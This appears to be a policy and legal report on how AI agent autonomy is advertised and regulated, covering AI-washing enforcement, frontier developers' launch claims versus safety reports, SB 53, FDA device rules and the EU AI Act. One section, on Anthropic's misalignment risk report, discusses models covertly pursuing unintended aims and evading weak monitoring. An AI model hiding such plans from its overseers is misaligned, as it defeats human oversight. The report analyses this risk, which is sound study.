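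Using people in this way is not deceptive in itself. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) treats human oversight as a normal part of legitimate AI systems, but classes advertising a service with people in the loop as fully autonomous, or concealing that people review the output, as AI washing. Presto could have sold the same product honestly as software backed by remote staff. Restaurants might still have bought it, though investors would probably have valued the company less.

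### Whether enforcement reaches only small sellers

These cases are arguably weak evidence about the companies whose agents most people use. Air AI could not pay its judgment, Nate had closed before the charges, and Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares. DLA Piper counted Air AI as the FTC's twelfth AI-washing case since 2024 and the seventh involving business opportunities or coaching. In business-opportunity and coaching cases, the FTC can often win on false promises of income without having to establish how well the AI works.

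The SEC's cases also tend to involve plainly false claims. Quinn Emanuel describes settlements in which two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 after claiming AI abilities they did not have. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising-technology company, pleaded guilty after allegedly inventing results for software meant to detect fake ad views, and received a sentence of a year and a day.

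Two criminal cases from 2026 continue the pattern. In April, prosecutors in New York indicted officers of a company that claimed to offer AI-driven business automation, but the charges concerned its finances, not the software's capabilities. In August, a California jury convicted the founder of a cryptocurrency startup who had told investors that its automatic trading platform was already running, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. The jury could decide whether the platform was running without defining autonomy.

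A case against a large developer would be harder because its agent usually works. The parties would dispute how often it fails, how much checking it needs and what customers took the advertising to mean. No agency has had to prove those things in the four main cases here. The settlements also set no binding precedent for a case against a larger defendant.

Federal policy adds some uncertainty. The White House's 2025 AI plan called for a review of earlier FTC investigations to remove legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Later that year, the FTC cited the White House's directive when it set aside an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, CFO Dive reported. But the Rytr case was about customers using the tool to write fake reviews, not false claims about the tool itself. After the plan appeared, the FTC voted 3 to 0 to sue Air AI, which suggests it still considers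 false advertising a proper target.

Agencies have also acted against large companies. The SEC obtained $125 million from the truck maker Nikola, whose promotional video showed a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. California's DMV pursued Tesla over product names even though its cars could do much of what Tesla advertised. But agencies have mostly chosen cases in which the product did not work or the seller had hidden how it worked.

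The DoNotPay case is the most practical model for examining a large developer's claims. If a developer advertises that an agent can do a professional's job without supervision, the FTC can ask what evidence it had at the time. A large developer will usually have far more test results than DoNotPay did, so the dispute would be over whether those results support the advertised claim. For example, an agent's success on a set of coding problems does not necessarily show that a company can stop reviewing the code it writes.

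Small penalties weaken the deterrent for sellers of any size. Presto paid nothing, and Air AI's operators will return only a small share of what they collected, though they may already have spent the rest. Prison is a more serious threat, but prosecutors have reserved it for people accused of lying to investors, so a company that misleads only its customers currently risks much less.

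## What developers of frontier AI agents say to customers and in safety documents

Most of the agencies' cases against sellers of AI agents concerned products that did not work, so those cases offer little guidance on products that usually work. The most capable agents come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models. Each typically publishes a launch post for customers, terms of service, and a system card or risk report on possible catastrophic harm when it releases a major model.

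Anthropic's documents allow the fullest comparison because METR has reviewed several of them. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is only for approved organizations. The table also includes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older coding model from OpenAI, because its launch post itself mentions the need for human review.

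| | Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended work | June 2026 launch post: both models can keep working without a person for longer than Anthropic's earlier ones | November 2025 launch post: the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests |
| Customer's duty to review | 2025 consumer terms: users should independently confirm outputs and actions before relying on them | December 2024 terms of use: users must evaluate outputs, with human review as appropriate |
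| Autonomy threshold | August 2026 risk report: catastrophic risk from automated research is "low" | November 2025 system card: the model is below the "High" level for AI self-improvement |

### Whether customers can stop checking

In its launch post of June 9, 2026, Anthropic supported its claim with a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had completed a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 had spent over a week on "largely autonomous" genomics research. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a model to recognize cells that play the same role in different animals.

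These claims do not contradict the terms, which cover whether a customer should trust a particular result. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms also leave business customers to decide where human review is appropriate, which is more realistic than expecting them to check every action.

But a customer who reviews the work may find it hard to save as much time as the launch post describes. Suppose Stripe's migration changed 1% of the code and a reviewer could read 500 lines an hour. Reading all 500,000 changed lines would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Automated tests could replace much of that reading, but they only catch mistakes that someone thought to test for.

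In its 2025 launch post for Codex-Max, OpenAI told developers to review the agent's work before deploying it, and said that review becomes more important as tasks get longer. Anthropic instead writes, on the undated product page for its latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, that the model "questions and verifies its own work". It also says that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days, direct more than a thousand other agents, and flag results that it cannot reproduce.

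A reasonable customer could take the sentence about verification as a reason to check less. That may be justified if the model catches most of its own mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't state on the page what share it catches. Under the FTC's net-impression test, the verification sentence seems riskier than the claim about working for days, because it bears directly on whether a person needs to check the result.

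The word "agent" does little to define the customer's role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model controls how it does the work. A system could meet either definition and still need someone to check everything it produces. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, in which some users misunderstood when a person had to take over, and others hesitated to give instructions because they did not know how far the agent would go.

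### The Remote Labor Index

Running time is a poor guide to how much review an agent's work needs, since an agent can work for days and still produce something unusable. The Remote Labor Index gives customers more relevant information. Researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. They collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about eleven and a half hours.

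The agent receives the client's brief and files and works without help. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the project counts as a success if they judge the agent's work at least as good. The resulting success rate is close to an unassisted completion rate, which Presto's investors never received for its product.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2, which it launched on November 9, 2026, succeeded on 41.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, and the previous version of Fable 17.9%.

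An advertisement in 2025 that an agent could do a freelancer's job alone would have been wrong about 39 times in 40. Thirteen months later, the same claim about Fable 5.2 would be wrong about three times in five. A seller's claim can become much more accurate while its disclaimers stay the same, but a customer who handed over 100 such projects would still get about 59 results that were worse than a professional's.

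The customer also has to find those 59. The index measures how often an agent succeeds, but not whether it can detect its own failures. If an agent flagged 50 of the 59 and no good work, nine of the remaining 50 deliveries, or 18%, would be bad, so most customers would still want to check all 50.

The score does not give Fable's failure rate for all work, because many of the index's projects involve design or media and Anthropic markets the model mainly for technical work. Fable scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test. The index would also count work slightly below a professional's standard as a failure, even though a client might happily accept it at a small fraction of the price.

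### What a research threshold measures

A developer's autonomy threshold usually concerns a specific danger, such as AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. An agent could write ordinary business software for 24 hours without reaching that level.

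Anthropic's threshold depends on the pace of the whole company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how it works under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic meets the threshold if two things are true:

- It observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
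- The speedup is plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic could meet this test even if people supervised every experiment, as long as AI made those people fast enough. An agent could also spend a week converting a customer's old code without speeding up AI research. The June claims about long unattended work are therefore compatible with a finding that automated research posed little risk.

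Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' labor about four to nine times to double the pace of overall progress. Progress also comes from more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms. In that simple model, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so the required speedup in labor is the square of two to three.

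Cotra puts the current requirement closer to a tenfold speedup, because each further improvement is harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. The estimate is very rough, but it shows that the threshold requires much more than an agent that finishes long tasks.

METR's tests of Mythos 5 also help explain the difference. On the day of the June launch, METR (2026) published results from 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR tested had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It cautioned that its tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

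Agents do better when the goal is fixed. In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could complete such tasks even when a person would need weeks. The original program determines what a correct copy must do, whereas a researcher has to decide which questions and measurements are worth pursuing.

The genomics project is harder to separate from METR's finding because it lasted more than a week and involved research decisions. But Anthropic called it "largely" rather than fully autonomous, and reported one success without saying how many similar projects had failed. A single success cannot establish reliability over longer projects, which is what METR was asking about.

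A safety threshold can also reveal more capability than a company's advertising does. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). GPT-6 Astra later matched a professional on only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index projects, so a model can be dangerous in one field and still need close supervision in another.

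### Where the different questions do not explain the gap

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field to be very low. METR (2026) agreed in a review published in May, but mostly because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6.

METR would probably have disagreed if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

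Anthropic later changed its threshold for automated AI research and listed the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026). A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company rated this risk "low" with less conviction than before. Anthropic's models were doing so well on its best tests of individual tasks that the tests could no longer measure further progress.

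In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Launch claims and terms of service are irrelevant to this disagreement, because METR was assessing the same models under Anthropic's own policy.

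METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its research threshold. The middle estimate supports that view, but at the low end of the range Anthropic would still be well short.

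Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is sensible for safety as well as commercial reasons, but readers must take METR's judgment largely on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

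The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra reports that the statement appeared in its S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public. Four months of progress could explain why Anthropic sounded more cautious about the threshold in August than in November, but not why METR doubted the July models.

### A safety argument that depends on limited ability

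Anthropic's risk report also covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication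 but made no redactions.

The launch post describes the model as extraordinarily capable, while the review argues that it is safe because of what it cannot do. Both can be true, partly because they concern different abilities. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities". A model may be excellent at migrating code at its users' request, yet unable to carry out a harmful plan for long without someone noticing.

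This explanation becomes weaker with each release. Planning over several days, directing other agents and recovering from errors are useful in honest work, but they would also help a model that was hiding something. The October review covered models from July, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. A company that advertises this kind of progress needs new evidence each time it argues that limited ability keeps its models safe.

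### False statements under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute contains two bans on materially false or misleading statements:

- No frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk.
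- A large developer also may not make one about whether it follows the safety framework that the law requires it to publish.

A developer has a defense if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Exaggerating how well an agent can manage a company's accounts would ordinarily fall outside this definition, even if many customers lost money.

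| Anthropic's statement | Whether SB 53's bans apply |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 can work alone for longer than earlier models | No, this is an ordinary product claim |
| Fable 5.2 verifies its own work | No, for the same reason |
| Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tests | Probably, since this concerns how Anthropic manages a serious cyber risk |
| Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | Yes |
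| Anthropic has or has not met its AI research threshold | Uncertain |

The third statement comes from the Fable 5 launch post, so one page can contain both regulated and unregulated claims. Anthropic also disclosed there that a UK government institute had made progress toward a general method of bypassing the safeguards. That disclosure would help Anthropic argue that it had acted in good faith.

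The last statement is uncertain because faster AI research is not itself one of the listed dangers. The second ban could apply if the threshold were part of the framework Anthropic must publish under SB 53. But in December 2025, Anthropic released a separate framework to comply with that law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A false claim about the voluntary policy might still mislead people about catastrophic risk, though the attorney general would have to prove the connection.

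The good-faith defense probably protects honest mistakes such as the miscounted survey answer. Judging more serious claims would require access to the evidence behind them. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from the documents it requires if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could see more than the public can.

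New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions about their required safety documents. Lawmakers later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

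Both laws are about safety, so neither requires a developer to publish how often its agent fails at ordinary work. Under SB 53, a developer must disclose a new model's intended uses but not its success rate at them. Customers with a complaint about an agent's success rate must rely on the general consumer laws that the FTC used against DoNotPay, and investors must rely on securities laws.

### Companies that blame the system's autonomy

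After something goes wrong, a company may emphasize a system's autonomy to avoid responsibility.

Air Canada tried a version of this argument in a dispute about its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

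In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada had in effect described the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

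The chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. A company that sells an AI agent is in a stronger position if its terms clearly require review, since Moffatt had no such warning about the chatbot. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in its defense that the system autonomously caused the harm. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another person.

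Suppose an accounting firm leaves an agent running over a weekend and the agent deletes a client's records. If the client sues, the firm cannot escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. The firm may still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable. The two arguments could sound very similar, and courts will have to distinguish them.

If the client also sues the developer, the developer can cite the terms of service and argue that the firm should have supervised the agent. AB 316 still allows that argument, so the duty to review could matter more in court than it did when the firm bought the product. The firm could respond by citing the launch post, because a developer that advertised days of unattended work could hardly claim that it didn't expect a customer to leave the agent unattended for a weekend.

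## Laws in which advertising helps to decide the class

Under US medical device law and the EU's AI Act, regulators can use a seller's advertising as evidence of a product's purpose, and that purpose helps decide which rules apply. A company that makes a bold claim to customers may therefore take on the duties that come with it. By contrast, advertising has no effect on a driving feature's SAE level.

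### How a claim can make software a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if the company behind it intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and many of them need its clearance or approval before anyone can sell them.

The FDA does not have to accept a company's account of its own intent. Its regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. The text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), lists labeling claims, "advertising matter" and oral or written statements by company representatives as possible evidence. The product's design and distribution can also count. The FDA has said it may consider design when deciding whether a product is a device at all, according to Sidley's *Five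 Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021).

Suppose a company sells a wristband that measures heart rate:

1. The company advertises the wristband for tracking exercise. Activity monitors that nobody intends or markets for a medical purpose are not devices, so the FDA does not regulate it as one.
2. The company starts advertising the same wristband as a way to detect an irregular heart rhythm. This is evidence that it now intends the product to diagnose a disease.
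3. The company looks for an exclusion. The one for decision-support software does not apply, because the wristband analyzes a signal from a sensor and gives the result to the wearer, not to a clinician.
4. The product is now a device, although the company has changed neither the sensor nor the code.

The reference to oral and written statements is broad enough that a chief executive's social media post could count as evidence of intended use. It is unclear whether the UN's rule on driver assistance covers such a post.

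Because of this rule, the law firm Faegre Drinker already advises sellers of wellness products to check that their claims and marketing do not focus on specific diseases (*Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The rule can therefore restrain advertising without an enforcement case. But a company can also tone down its advertising without changing the product, and still sell it to people who will use it to watch for heart problems.

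Under 801.4, the FDA can also infer intent when a company knows that customers use its product for a purpose it does not advertise. But if the FDA has already authorized the device, knowing that health care providers use it for something else is not enough on its own to show that the company intends the new use.

### Software that supports or replaces a clinician's judgment

The FDA comes closest to regulating by autonomy in its rules on clinical decision-support software, which helps health professionals choose tests, diagnoses and treatments. In 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, is the agency's current guidance on the exclusion. It is not binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all of them:

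- The company does not intend it to analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as the waveform of a heartbeat.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

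The FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software "intended to replace or direct" the professional's judgment. A prioritized list of treatments is acceptable, but a single, specific diagnosis or instruction normally is not. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still a device, so the FDA could change this policy without a new law.

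The guidance contains pairs of similar products that the FDA would treat differently:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a summary and suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image itself to produce the findings |
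| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

In each pair, the regulated software either works with data that is harder for a clinician to check or leaves less time to check it. The FDA also considers how automated the software is. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and notes that this bias gets worse when a decision is urgent.

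A sales claim could make software ineligible for the exclusion from FDA device regulation, because the exclusion depends on the company's intent. Suppose a company promises hospitals that its radiology tool's reports are ready to file without a radiologist's review. The FDA could use that promise as evidence that the company intends the tool to replace the radiologist's judgment. The company would then have trouble relying on its manual, even if the manual tells radiologists to review every report.

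The exception for a single recommendation makes this boundary less clear. It means that software doesn't have to list a second, inappropriate treatment just to avoid regulation. But a clinician who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with, and the company has a reason to claim that no other answer was appropriate. The National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge such claims, though one of the FDA's examples gives some guidance by referring to alternative diagnoses being "highly improbable".

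Critics argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance held back useful software and imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

### How often marketing and FDA clearances disagree

A rule that uses advertising as evidence works only if someone reads it. For *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) read the advertising by hand for devices that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. All were cleared through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

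The researchers screened about 3,500 records and found public clearance summaries for about 1,100. They kept the 119 devices with significant software components and compared each summary with the company's marketing:

- **Consistent:** 96 devices (81%). The marketing matched the summary on whether the device used AI.
- **Contentious:** 8 devices (7%). The marketing hinted at AI with words such as "smart", but the summary did not mention it.
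- **Discrepant:** 15 devices (13%). The marketing claimed AI or used related terms such as "machine learning", but the summary did not mention AI and the device was not on the FDA's public list of AI devices.

NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain, was one device whose marketing did not match its clearance summary. The company advertised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", but in the summary it mentioned an algorithm and did not discuss AI.

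The review shows that mismatches were fairly common, but it is only indirect evidence about autonomy, because Clark and colleagues checked whether companies mentioned AI, not whether they exaggerated what a device could do without a clinician. A public summary leaves out much of a company's application, so the FDA may have known about AI that the summary did not mention. Some marketing was hard to obtain because companies released it only to potential buyers. The sample is more than four years old, and the FDA has cleared many AI devices since, so the share of mismatches today could be quite different.

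Even so, the FDA had already reviewed all 119 devices. Companies that decide their software falls outside the device definition do not have to apply for clearance, so there may be no file to compare with their advertising.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its intended purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III.

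Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as the use for which a system "is intended by the provider, including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Regulators find the purpose in the provider's instructions, "promotional or sales materials" and statements, and technical documentation. A provider therefore cannot limit a system's purpose in the manual while advertising a wider one.

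The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how advertising should help decide a system's class. The Commission published the draft for consultation on May 19 and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a company advertises an agent that "screens every applicant by itself" but tells customers in the manual that a recruiter makes each decision. The agent reads applications, scores applicants and produces a shortlist.

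Annex III, the high-risk list, covers systems that providers intend for recruiting or selecting people. The advertisement and the manual both describe that use, so the agent is covered whichever one a regulator believes. The European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect" at this step. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise tells employers that a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

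Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly.

| Condition | Example that could qualify | The screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Fails, because it scores people |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Fails, because no person has assessed the applicants yet |
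| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Fails, because it makes new assessments |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal rules | Fails, because it evaluates individual cases |

The agent would not qualify for the exemption even if it met one of these conditions, because the exemption never applies to profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely job performance.

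The company also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the agent into modules that read, sort and score applications. The Commission would assess connected modules as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it explicitly applies this to agents.

Because the agent is high-risk, Article 14 requires the company to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The manual's promise that a recruiter will make the decision describes part of what the law requires of high-risk systems, so it does not exempt the agent from that classification.

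The conflict between the advertisement and the manual matters more here. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's level of autonomy and the context in which customers use it. Intended purpose also affects how regulators judge compliance. Since the company sold an agent that screens applicants alone, they could reasonably ask whether its safeguards are strong enough for that use.

An advertisement could determine the class of even a simple product. Suppose a company's documentation describes a tool that only converts résumés into a standard format, which might qualify for an exemption as a narrow procedural task. If the company advertises that the tool finds the best candidates, a regulator can use the advertisement to reject the exemption.

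### When the high-risk rules start to apply

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. An amendment moved their start date for systems on the Annex III list, including hiring tools, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk systems, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament updates. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply.

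The hypothetical agent's seller therefore has another year before Article 14 applies. It might have longer, because systems on the market before a cut-off date generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly. That may be little help to a company that updates its agent often. Other EU laws, including those on data and consumer protection, apply in the meantime.

### Who compares the advertising with the file

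Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether its system is high-risk. A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must record its reasons before selling the system and must register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the record, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

Customers and competitors can compare the advertising with the database. But the registration duty covers only systems on the Annex III list that the provider exempts. If a company decides that its tool is not on the list, it has nothing to register. An authority would then have to notice the advertising or receive a complaint to know there was anything to check.

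The rules for regulated products also leave providers some room to influence how their AI is classified. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, explains that AI has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for convenience, automation or user assistance does not count. A company could describe a feature as a convenience in its file while telling customers that it prevents accidents. Article 3(12) lets an authority use the sales claim against the company, but again only if the authority checks the company's advertising.

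### Agents with no single purpose

A wristband or a hiring tool has a fairly clear use, but a general-purpose agent might both write code and rank job applicants, and its developer may not have designed it specifically for either task.

The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose will include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban on such uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

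This would prevent a developer from advertising an agent that handles all of a company's office work while relying on a line in the terms to keep it out of the high-risk class. But it could also make an agent high-risk because of uses that its developer never mentioned. Developers could argue that failing to exclude a use is different from intending it, and that Article 3(12) covers only what the provider has specified. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

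Developers will probably respond by clearly excluding hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses in all their materials. Some customers will use the agents for those purposes anyway. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A small firm that tells a general agent to rank its job applicants could therefore take on obligations written for software developers, probably without knowing it.

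US device law also leaves the status of general-purpose products uncertain. A chatbot's developer may disclaim medical use while knowing that many people ask it about their symptoms. The FDA could treat that knowledge as evidence of intent, and the exclusion for decision-support software does not cover advice to patients. But by policy the FDA does not enforce its rules against some lower-risk software, so a chatbot could meet the definition of a device without facing the usual requirements.

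### Adding a human reviewer

A seller should not be able to change a product's class under the AI Act by adding a person who approves its output, because the Commission would not let a provider exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The person's role matters only if it shows that the system's own task is limited, for example to polishing work that a person has already finished.

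The tactic has a better chance with the FDA, since software can fall outside the device class if the company intends a clinician to review its recommendations. The FDA asks for more than an approval button. It recommends that companies explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used, how well it performed in validation studies, and what patient information is missing, and it says some developers may need usability tests. But the guidance does not generally require evidence that clinicians check the recommendations in practice, and research on driver assistance suggests that people often supervise less closely than the instructions require.

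In the EU, having a reviewer in name only affects whether oversight is adequate, not how the agent is classified. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the agent shortlists 100. Spending two minutes on each application would take a recruiter more than 33 hours, so the employer may ask the recruiter to read only the shortlist. A person would then approve every interview, as promised in the manual, but nobody would look at the 900 people the agent rejected. The agent would still be high-risk, and an authority could find the oversight inadequate. To do so, it would need to know how recruiters actually use the agent, which it could not learn from the advertisement or the manual.

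## Labels and certificates for AI agents

Researchers have proposed autonomy levels and certificates that could show how much human help an agent needs in practice. However, the proposals use similar names for different measures.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without user involvement. Each of its five levels corresponds to a role for the user.

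| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans the work | Starting or approving each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Taking over at any time, with a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Giving detailed feedback |
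| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approving or refusing, and setting conditions in advance |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues show how one agent could handle the same request at every level. A user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. At Level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 2, the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. A Level 3 agent does both but asks the user which topics to explore further. A Level 4 agent chooses the datasets itself and interrupts the user only for something like a password. At Level 5, the user gets a finished report with no chance to correct it along the way.

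The model and its tools are the same in all five versions, so a higher level doesn't mean a better product. A customer could easily misread the number, as people do with the SAE scale.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale more directly. Its levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2, the person must be ready to take control at any time, much like a Level 2 driver. At A.3, the system does most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in all others.

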